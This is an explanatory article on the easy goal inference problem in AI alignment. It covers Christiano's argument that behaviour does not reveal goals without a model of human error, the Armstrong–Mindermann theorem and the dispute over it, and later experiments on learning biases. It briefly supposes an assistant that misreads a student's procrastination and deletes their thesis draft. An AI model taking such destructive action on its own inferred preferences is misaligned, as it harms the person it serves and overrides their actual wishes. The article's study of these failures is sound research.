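# The easy goal inference problem: why learning what people want requires a model of their mistakes

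## Christiano's argument of 2015: inferring goals requires a model of mistakes

The easy goal inference problem is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. It concerns machines that infer a person's goals from the person's behavior. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed it in 2015 in a short blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argued that a machine with unlimited computing power and complete data on what a person would do in every situation could still be unable to work out what the person wants. People make mistakes, and their behavior alone doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

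Learning goals from behavior is attractive because nobody knows how to write the goals down. Rohin Shah points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results. Machine learning, however, is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast number when it has data, so perhaps a good enough learner would find the goal in data about people's behavior.

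### Policies, rewards and noise

An agent's *policy* describes what it does in every situation. A *reward function* assigns each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

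That inference needs some assumption about how goals turn into actions. The simplest is that people always take the best action open to them, but then a single slip ruins everything: a driver who misses the exit must have wanted to miss it. Researchers therefore usually assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

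P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a))

Here V(a) is the value of action a to the person, and β, which is at least zero, measures how rational the person is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses this formula and traces it to work by Luce in 1959 and Ziebart in 2010. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the best action. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

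An *error model* is any account of how a person's actions depart from what would best serve their goals. Noisy rationality is a convenient error model because its mistakes are random and average out with enough data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making, but objects that a fixed β treats every departure from the goal as uniform noise, so it cannot represent *systematic bias*, meaning errors that go in the same direction each time. Most current Bayesian IRL methods also require their designers to specify β rather than infer it from the data, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

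### The problem with the ordinary difficulties removed

Christiano began with a plan for controlling AI in which the system observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions along the way. He liked this plan because researchers could start building such systems at once and would notice if their ability to control AI fell behind their ability to build it. But the plan assumed that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values the human is imperfectly pursuing, which he thought was optimistic.

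He isolated that assumption by removing every other difficulty. The machine has unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table that lists what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants."

This is why he called the problem easy. Data cannot run short, since the table covers even situations too rare or too dangerous to stage, and it includes the person's answers to any question because answering is behavior too. The output may be approximate, and it need not be a reward function. The remaining question is what to do with the table. Christiano cared about this question because he expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver good predictions of human behavior and the ability to match experts anyway, and he wanted to know what else controlling AI would require.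 In 2015 he judged the problem wide open, and still very tough even when the human is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

One reader objected that the table leaves out desires that never affect behavior. If a mind had two desires and a filter that let only one of them affect action or speech, no record of its behavior, however long, would reveal the other. This may be true of people to some degree, but the problem asks only for a reasonable approximation, so the objection matters only if much of what people care about never affects what they say or do, and Christiano's difficulty arises even when no desires are hidden.

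The post first appeared on Christiano's blog about AI control. It reached a wider readership in November 2018, when Shah reprinted it in a sequence on value learning on the Alignment Forum, a newly launched online venue for alignment researchers. Shah (2018) announced the sequence in *Alignment Newsletter #31* as one of three that the forum would publish in daily posts. In the sequence, Shah calls the problem *ambitious value learning*. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines this as learning a utility function (here equivalent to a reward function) that captures what humans care about, so that a system better than humans at optimizing it can do better for them than they could do for themselves. Its assumption about data is as generous as Christiano's, since one may place a human in any simulated environment, with fake memories of a whole life, and see what happens. Christiano confirmed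 in the comments that he had meant the same thing by "goal inference".

### Why accuracy is not enough

If a machine modeled a person's behavior perfectly and acted on that model, it would reproduce the person's behavior, including every mistake. That is fine for matching an expert. But many of the uses Christiano had in mind require better decisions than any available expert can make, and he thought control would be hardest in those cases.

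Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." To do better than the person, the machine has to depart from the person's policy somewhere, and the error model determines which parts of the person's behavior it keeps and which it discards.

Machine learning's usual way to find a good error model would be to try many models and keep the one that predicts best. But prediction tests only the combined output of goal and error, so it doesn't show how to separate the two.

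In an online exchange about the post, a reader thought the problem could be solved in about a hundred lines of mathematics by describing a general reinforcement learning agent with an unknown reward function, then using unlimited inference to find the reward function that best explains the human data. Christiano agreed that the result would predict people very well, but saw no reason why the inferred reward function should represent the person's values. It could, for example, give 1 whenever the latest action matches what a human would have done. A perfect maximizer of that reward reproduces everything in the data, including the errors, so it fits better than any accurate model of someone pursuing real goals imperfectly. A more powerful optimizer given the same reward function would still only imitate the human. After writing out the equations, the reader conceded that the agent's model of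 the world and its reward function could stand in for each other. He proposed using structure from neuroscience to separate them, which might require reverse engineering the brain.

People could instead write the error model by hand. Christiano found the existing ones very simple. Some added random noise to the observations of the expert's behavior, and others assumed the expert chose randomly but favored better actions. He objected that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with noise added. He doubted that describing how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than describing all of human behavior. One reason, he argued in the same online exchange, is that an error model can predict what a person will fail to think of in time only if it already describes how the person thinks. His claim about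 the difficulty is a judgment, and nobody has a measure of how long such a description would have to be.

Christiano allowed that cognitive science might eventually supply the description, but thought it much more likely to show that the question was not well defined. The most principled answer to what the brain optimizes is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone was asking about. Elsewhere he listed simple ways a person might have no fixed goal. Someone could be made up of processes with different preferences, or have preferences that change over time or depend on the options available. He also asked what it would mean to infer a committee's preferences from its decisions when its members have not yet reached a sensible compromise. A critic answered that if there are no real values behind our choices, it is hard to see how any choice could be a mistake. This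 dispute is an old one in philosophy, and the argument about error models doesn't depend on it, because predictive accuracy would not identify people's goals even if everyone had definite ones.

### A snack and a salad

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose someone chooses a snack over a salad 80% of the time. If they are noisily rational with β = 1, the odds of 4 to 1 imply that exp(V(snack) − V(salad)) = 4, so the snack is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to them than the salad. Under this model, their salad choices are mistakes.

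Now suppose that temptation adds 2 to the snack's pull at the moment of choice but nothing to its worth. The snack's pull must still exceed the salad's by 1.39 to produce the observed odds. Subtracting the 2 that temptation adds gives −0.61, so the salad is worth 0.61 more than the snack.

The noise account and the temptation account both predict snacks 80% of the time. They give the same probability to every possible sequence of lunches, so observing a million more lunches would not favor either. But a machine built to help would serve the snack every day if it used the noise account, and would keep the snacks out of sight if it used the temptation account.

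If the temptation account is true, help based on the noise account is worse than no help. Without help, the person eats the salad one day in five and loses an average of 0.49 a day compared with always eating it. When the machine brings the snack every day, the loss rises to 0.61, because the person no longer eats the salad even one day in five. Christiano suspected that this happens generally. He thought that, given endless data and a rich enough set of situations, most or all of the IRL models in the literature would end up doing whatever the person most often does in each situation.

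Changing β doesn't help, because β affects only the size of the inferred preference, and the error is in its direction. Under the noise account, the snack is ahead by 0.69 at β = 2 and by 2.77 at β = 0.5, and it stays ahead at every positive β.

The lookup table holds far more than lunches, but the additional data can also fit both accounts. Suppose the table shows that when the same person orders a week ahead, they choose the salad 65% of the time. The temptation account predicts this if temptation works only at close range. The noise account can explain it too, if the person wants one thing for today and another for next week, and pursues both with a little noise. The table contains both choices but no ranking of them. To treat the advance order as the real preference, one must assume that people see their own interests more clearly from a distance. Many people would say this of themselves,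 and they may well be right, but their statements are also data in the table, and somebody still has to decide how much to trust them.

### Where simple error models are good enough

IRL can still work on small problems. Christiano accepted that in narrow enough domains, such as driving from one place to another, people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. A driver's mistakes are mostly small and scattered, and few drivers have a persistent urge to steer away from their destination. Designing a city, running a company or setting good policies is different, because the consequences spread beyond any one domain.

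He later used this contrast to distinguish two kinds of system in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow system learns the subgoals a person is pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. An ambitious system learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing their goals after they die. *What is narrow value learning?*, from Shah's sequence, adds a reason why ambitious value learning is harder: people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that no human has met. A narrow system avoids this problem because it is not expected to generalize that far, and in its simplest form it only imitates.

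Christiano asked researchers who pursued goal inference for AI control to pay particular attention to modeling mistakes and to finding a policy better than the one the machine learns from. He also wanted more theory, partly because it might point toward other approaches. Later theoretical work includes a proof that behavior does not determine preferences. On the practical side, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the error model from data. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the same noise assumption is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models on people's judgments of their outputs.

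### Replies to the argument

Readers of the 2018 reprint proposed several solutions. One suggested modelling people as reasoners with limited computation, like AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that plans as well as it can within fixed limits on running time and program length. Suppose a person is offered a plain choice about shooting themselves in the foot and declines, so they evidently value the foot. They are then asked whether some very distant digit of pi is even, and are shot in the foot because they get it wrong. A machine that assumes people reason perfectly would infer that they enjoy being shot when asked about mathematics. One that accounts for limited computation would infer that the question was too hard and give more weight to the easy choice.

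This does show that some errors can be told apart from goals in a principled way. Christiano agreed that one should model people as bounded reasoners, and asked what kind. The commenter suggested considering every pairing of a goal with a bounded decision procedure, starting with a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that favors simple goals and fast, roughly correct procedures, and updating on what the person does. Christiano replied that this result depended on the prior, and that the open problem was to manage without relying on it. That reliance is easy to miss in the pi case, because everyone already agrees on the answer the prior gives. The snack case supports his point. Choosing lunch takes little computation, so the prior would have to settle in advance whether a weakness for snacks belongs to the goal or to the faulty procedure.

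Some later evidence suggests that people interpret one another as bounded reasoners. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants watched an agent move through puzzles and judged at several points which gem it was trying to reach. A model that allowed for mistakes in both planning and action matched their judgments better overall than Boltzmann noise did, although it did slightly worse on cases that involved only mistakes in action. Because the models were scored against what observers believed about the agent, the experiment supports bounded planning as a description of how people model each other's mistakes, and a machine could borrow that model. The experiment did not test whether people are right when they apply it to, say, a friend's eating habits.

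Another commenter proposed that an AI model only the human errors that bear on catastrophic or disempowering actions, which a short description of a few cognitive limitations might cover. The AI would not need to know whether people would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta. This seems the most practical of the proposals, but it gives up the aim of surpassing human judgment in general. It also still needs an error model for the decisions it covers, which include some of the largest and least familiar that people face, far from the narrow domains where simple models are known to work. The commenter did not say which limitations the description would include. A related suggestion was to fall back on preserving a person's agency wherever their preference is unclear. But a machine that assumes noisy rationality would not classify the snack eater's preference as unclear, because its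 confidence in the preference it infers grows with each lunch it observes.

Another proposal was to extrapolate instead of cataloguing mistakes. People would get more and more information about the outcomes of their actions, and more time to think, and the AI would generalize to the limit where both are unlimited. Christiano's own alternative is similar. He was pessimistic about finding hidden goals inside behavior, so he preferred to define value through a process of deliberation guided by the human policy. On this view, an outcome is good to the extent that the person would judge it good after long reflection, with plenty of time, a community of advisers and automated tools. This approach uses the lookup table for prediction, the one thing it is certainly good for, and people can check at least the short-run predictions against what they later say. Christiano did not think a real system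 could predict the end of a very long deliberation exactly, so the system would have to act on an uncertain estimate of where the deliberation was heading.

Shah doubted that such schemes escape the need for an error model. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, he replied to a similar proposal that it implicitly assumed people might be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most error models, and possibly good enough, but that it could still be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about their values. The proposer thought Shah's description was a stretch, since they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go. Elsewhere in the discussion, Shah and another commenter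 agreed that a person who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments may end up with different goals depending on which one they hear. Somebody therefore has to choose who the advisers are, which arguments come first and when the reflection stops, because the lookup table doesn't determine these. There are far fewer of these choices than there are human biases, and people can debate them openly.

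## 2017 to 2019: the proof that behavior does not determine preferences, and the dispute over it

Christiano had argued that a machine could predict people perfectly and still not know which of their actions were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a version of this. It also showed that the problem can't be solved by Occam's razor alone, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation when several fit the data equally well. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had at first thought the rule might help, as he admitted in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an October 2017 blog post that gave an early form of the argument.

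### Any reward function fits any behavior

The machine in this setup has as much information as Christiano's. It is given the environment's possible states, the actions open to the person, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. It is also given the person's policy π, which for simplicity specifies one action for each state. It is not given the reward function R, which assigns every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, or the *planner* p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person if p(R) = π, and the machine has to pick a good pair from the compatible ones.

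Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

The proof is this short because nothing yet limits what a planner can be. But it does mean that behavior alone excludes no reward function at all, and a machine that has to act on its guess can do very badly. *Regret* measures how badly: it is the value that a policy loses, by a given reward function, compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy m that the machine might follow,

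max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ · max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R)

Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. Let R be the reward function that allows the largest regret. The machine's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst achievable values of R, which is the largest possible regret. At least one of the two must therefore be half of that or more. Suppose the machine serves either a snack or a salad for lunch, and either the salad is worth 1 and the snack −1, or the reverse. If it serves the snack, its regret is 2 in the first case. If it flips a coin, its average regret is 1 in both cases, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case regret.

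Researchers already knew about ambiguities in IRL that they could tolerate. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best behavior unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same. Another ambiguity comes from observing too few situations. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the road or may only want to reach the office, and closing the road would show which. If the person acts optimally, observing them under every possible set of environmental dynamics removes this second ambiguity. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 comes from allowing the person to be irrational, and it remains even with observations from every possible environment.

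### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Results like Theorem 1 are called No Free Lunch theorems, and they show that a learner without assumptions can't do better than chance. The usual solution is a simplicity prior, which favors simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Their main result is that a simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem of inferring preferences from behavior.

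Take the snack eater again, with their behavior reduced to two states. When choosing lunch on the spot, they take the snack. When ordering a week ahead, they take the salad. At least five planner-reward pairs produce this policy:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximizing that reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Takes the better option, but gives in to a snack within reach | Salad 1, snack 0 | Always salad |
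| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 otherwise | Snack on the spot, salad in advance |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 otherwise | Salad on the spot, snack in advance |
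| Negated sensible | Flips the sign of the reward, then acts like the sensible planner | Salad −1, snack 0 | Always snack |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are the *degenerate* ones. Each consists of the policy plus a little extra code, with all the complexity in either the planner or the reward function. With only two states, every pair in the table is short. A real person's policy would need an enormous program, and the extra code would add almost nothing to its length.

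Proposition 7 uses this idea to show that each degenerate pair is longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most a small constant c. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function yields π, and a few fixed lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Proposition 8 covers the negated pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of its input before acting. If (p, R) is compatible, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them takes very little code, so the two pairs are about equally complex even though their reward functions are opposites.

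Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language. The result would be false in a language where the single character 0 stood for the sensible pair and everything else took a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the wrapping and negating operations never add more than c to a program's length. These operations are short in ordinary languages; the greedy planner, for instance, is a loop and a comparison. A peer reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that an earlier draft put no upper limit on c. The limit matters because each extra bit of allowance doubles the number of programs that could count as nearly simplest. The same reviewer thought the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and advised emphasizing simplicity.

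Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously make the approach work. Adding a penalty for long running times would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but not against the indifferent pair, which runs it only once. If the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex, a degenerate pair can use the indifferent method in half of the states and the greedy method in the other half. Still, the proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity and close relatives of it. Introducing the 2018 reprint of Armstrong's blog post, Shah noted that the proof does not clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine learning uses in practice, though he regarded it as suggestive there.

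### The part that is a conjecture

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity, but not how complex the sensible pair is. The sensible pair could still be the simplest of all, in which case a strict enough search for simplicity would find it. Conjecture 9 addresses this gap by proposing that any pair matching human judgments about rationality is well above the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann do not claim to prove this. Their arguments have to be mostly qualitative because, as they point out, a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

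They first argue that human biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to include how strong this anchoring effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy, because people disagree about what is irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Subjects who faced the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people violate standard decision theory, disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Lastly, people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

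### Normative assumptions

If simplicity can't select the sensible pair, people must be using something else, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. They present this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". Calculating how likely a policy is given a reward function requires summing over possible planners, weighted by their prior probabilities, and behavior doesn't provide those weights.

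The theorem does not establish how many such assumptions a machine would need. A commenter on the reprint thought a few obvious ones would do. He had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and this one observation seemed to him enough to rule out the anti-rational and negated explanations. Armstrong replied that a bit of information can rule out any particular bad reward function, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that adding enough information to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter doubted that it would take so much, and neither of them had a way to measure how much was needed. Armstrong did not see the result as a reason to abandon IRL, and said he wanted to make it work.

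Engineers often supply normative assumptions without noticing. In a later talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article the programmer thinks it should have kept. The programmer calls this a bug and patches it, but the judgment that the article wasn't clickbait came from the programmer's own values. The patch works for other users because people's values tend to be similar.

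### Alice and Bob at the poker table

Because the negated pair can seem contrived, the paper's appendix includes a more natural example. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards and the shared cards give her a full house, kings over tens, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. The odds of that are low, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, either of which ends the hand, and she calls.

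If Alice wants money, she has worked out the odds from the cards and expects to win. If she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, she has read his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and she expects to lose. For this one decision, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both versions of Alice act rationally given what they believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. The money program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. A reader can tell the two Alices apart from the code but not from the call.

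The example is weaker than the theorem because a complete policy does distinguish these two programs. If Alice had a worthless hand and Bob were just as confident, the money program would fold and the love program would call. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong acknowledges others' point that the uncertainty doesn't really persist beyond the single hand. He replies that people who interpret Alice's other hands are already making normative assumptions. Without those assumptions, an Alice who folds every losing hand could still be in love with Bob and consistently choose the opposite of what she wants.

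Reading an agent's code to find its preferences also requires assumptions. It works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" stands for what its name suggests, and brains don't come with variable names. In the talk, Armstrong drew an agent as a diagram in which knowledge and preferences jointly produce actions, and showed that one could swap the two once the labels were erased. His early post has an even simpler agent, which presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button. That one sentence describes the whole algorithm, yet the switch could be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from annoying social obligations, or a change in what gives it pleasure. One commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* answered that such a gadget has no more values than a retractable pen does. That seems right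 about the gadget, but Armstrong replied that many largely unexamined human values behave the same way.

A reader objected to Christiano by raising hidden desires that never affect speech or action, and these pose the same difficulty. Someone could find such desires only by inspecting the mechanism, and would still need a reason to call the inactive part a desire.

### A defense of Occam's razor

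On the forum LessWrong, a critic accepted the propositions but disputed the conjecture. He raised the possibility that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy, which is consistent with Propositions 7 and 8. The shortest program for π would then contain the sensible planner and reward function. Each degenerate pair is built from π, so it would contain them too and be slightly longer.

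He thought the paper's arguments for the conjecture missed this hypothesis. The sensible pair may be very complex, but so is human behavior, and the pair's complexity matters only if some other way of producing that behavior is shorter. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but the same is true of every program and its output. People have long failed to find a simple theory of rationality, but they have also failed so far to find a complete theory of physics, and few take that as evidence against Occam's razor.

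He also argued that the reasoning proves too much, because if degenerate pairs discredit the search for simple preferences, they should also discredit the search for simple laws of physics. Physicists explain events E by laws L and initial conditions C, with L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs fit this equation too, such as empty initial conditions with a law that lists everything that happens, or initial conditions that already contain all of E with a law that does nothing.

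Armstrong replied that physics has no equivalent of the second step. Physicists try to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy, and he agreed that a machine could find the policy. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* he imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. It is a worse theory, but a physicist could use it for every prediction without harm. Preferences are different because, as with the snack and the salad, a machine will act differently depending on which of two accounts it accepts, even if both predict the same behavior.

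The critic fairly answered that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and that a law that only lists actual events gives absurd answers. It would imply that if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes online, everything would have gone on as before. So physics does sometimes need the right decomposition. Another commenter accepted that the argument also counts against Occam's razor in physics, and thought that a search guided only by simplicity and accuracy would probably not find laws that could answer such questions. If it did, he would expect this to be because physics really works by simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting conditions. But he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior. This seems the better reason to treat physics and human preferences differently, although it is a view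 about brains and doesn't follow from Armstrong and Mindermann's mathematics.

Armstrong's other main reply was that a sensible pair contains information about bias. One can use it to compute how far the person falls short of their own goals in every state, and the answer varies in complicated ways, whereas a degenerate pair gives a constant. The sensible pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and this map of biases. The critic answered that this begs the question, since on his hypothesis the shortest program for the policy already contains the map. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to derive the map from the policy, but said that the critic would need to support that claim, and that nobody having found a way is evidence against it. He also calculated that if n programs up to the length of the joint program generate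 the policy, singling out the right one takes log₂ n extra bits. Nobody knows n for a human being, but the extra length would be about 10 bits for a thousand programs and over 3,000 bits if n had a thousand digits.

Armstrong thought the negated pair would defeat Occam's razor even if the critic were right about everything else. The critic replied that one can negate any theory twice, and a search for the simplest theory drops the extra minus signs. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because under a simplicity prior 10 extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely, and a machine that favored the sensible reward function over its opposite by a thousand to one would act on the sensible one. But Proposition 8 doesn't establish which of the two is shorter. If the negated version were shorter by 10 bits, the machine would pursue the opposite of what the person wants with the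 same confidence.

Theorem 1, the regret bound and the two propositions still hold after this exchange, and they show that fit and approximate simplicity don't identify a reward function. The stronger claim in the paper's title needs Conjecture 9, which remains unproved. The critic also suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, but for a different reason. He thought the simplest account of a brain would probably have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, and that people would have to debate which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

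Another LessWrong user, Veedrac, questioned whether results about arbitrary functions apply to people. He argued that a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes may not be as simple as one who pursues bad outcomes but always chooses the action that serves them worst, even if the functions describing them are equally simple. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that having preferences is an interpretation that observers place on an agent, and that this interpretation feels simple to people because they evolved machinery for empathy. An angry Thor seemed a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism to the ancient Norse, though a program for an angry god would be far longer. Veedrac still held that it is an objective fact that he prefers a happy life to agony. They could both be right about what a machine needs, since Armstrong's practical conclusion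 was only that designers must give the machine something like human empathy before its reading of people's preferences will match their own.

### Whether people can simply say what they want

A later commenter in the same LessWrong thread proposed a more direct solution. People also say things about themselves, such as that a more rational version of them would be exercising instead of watching television, and they would deny that their reward function is empty. The commenter argued that a machine should accept only pairs that agree with such statements, which seems to rule out the degenerate ones. He thought the impossibility result would still hold for a mind drawn at random from all possible minds, but that for an alien from this universe, one could also use how it probably evolved and what it seemed to be saying about its values.

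Armstrong answered that a statement is one more act, and that the machine has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. The formalism supports this, because talking is part of the policy, so every compatible pair already predicts each sentence the person will say. The greedy pair, for example, explains the remark about exercise by a reward for making that remark. To count the remark as evidence that the person would rather exercise, the machine must assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. It must also connect their words to things in the world.

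This is a normative assumption, but it is far more modest than a catalog of human biases, and most people would accept some form of it. The hard part is specifying the exceptions, because people lie, flatter themselves, and fail to notice some of their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite surveys going back to the 1980s in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions, so the assumption would also have to specify which answers to believe.

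## 2019 to 2026: attempts to learn human error, and the cost of a wrong error model

Behavior doesn't determine preferences, so anyone who wants to infer preferences from it has to add an assumption. Shah surveyed the options in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018). The most direct is to assume something about the error model, for example that people discount the future in a particular way. Another is to look inside the planner, which for people means studying the brain. A designer could also assume some link between behavior and preferences, such as that regret is bad, or that what people say and what they do should mostly agree. Shah was optimistic about comparing speech with action, but knew of no work that tried to resolve conflicts between them. Other researchers accept that the inferred reward function will be somewhat wrong and optimize it less hard. A *quantilizer*,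 for instance, picks at random from the top few percent of actions instead of taking the best one.

Many value learning systems also keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one. Shah pointed out that this doesn't remove the problem. Once the system has learned everything it can, it maximizes the average of the remaining reward functions, which is itself a single reward function. Suppose a machine gives the noise account of the snack eater a probability of 0.7 and the temptation account 0.3. The snack's reward is higher by 1.39 under the first account and lower by 0.61 under the second, so on average it is higher by 0.79. The machine therefore serves the snack every day, however many more lunches it observes.

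### Writing in a known bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, included hyperbolic discounting in the error model. An agent with this bias multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and steps of a day, it takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, while a *sophisticated* agent does. On the way to a vegetarian cafe, the naive agent walks past a donut store and gives in, while the sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the store. Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. When an agent ate donuts on two trips out of three, their model still gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the cafe, whereas a model without the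 bias inferred a preference for donuts. The 120 participants in an experiment also favored explanations in which the agents gave in to temptation or avoided it, though they had already seen evidence that the agents liked the cafe. The model can infer that an agent gave in to temptation only because its designers included hyperbolic discounting among the possibilities.

### Learning the planner from data

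Assuming a particular bias helps only if the person has it. Suppose a graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again. The example comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, in which Shah and three coauthors tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it.

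They needed assumptions to get around the impossibility theorem. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always pursued the opposite of their goals could also plan the same way everywhere. So they tried two further assumptions, both normative, one at a time. In one version, the machine knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the other, it assumes that the person is close to optimal.

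The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network modeled on a standard planning algorithm. It takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When some rewards were known, the researchers trained the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior on those tasks. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards until the network reproduced the demonstrator's behavior on the remaining tasks. When no rewards were known, they trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

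The demonstrations in the experiments all came from 12 programs, not from people. The programs moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One was optimal, two were the naive and sophisticated discounters, one could see only nearby rewards, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated it. The other six were the same programs with Boltzmann noise added. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their rewards, and the machine had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

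The score is the percentage of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner obtains using the inferred reward function. The table's last column gives the paper's own averages, and the middle columns average its results separately for noise-free and noisy demonstrators.

| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
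| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network and rewards learned together, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network and rewards learned together, no such start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but its advantage over assuming optimality came entirely from the noisy demonstrators. Assuming optimality did just as well for the noise-free demonstrators, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and a machine that identifies that square can do nearly as well as possible. Learning helped most when demonstrators were both biased and noisy. For the noisy naive and sophisticated discounters,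 the planner learned from known rewards scored 98.5% and 98.8%, while assuming noisy rationality scored 77.3% and 74.5%.

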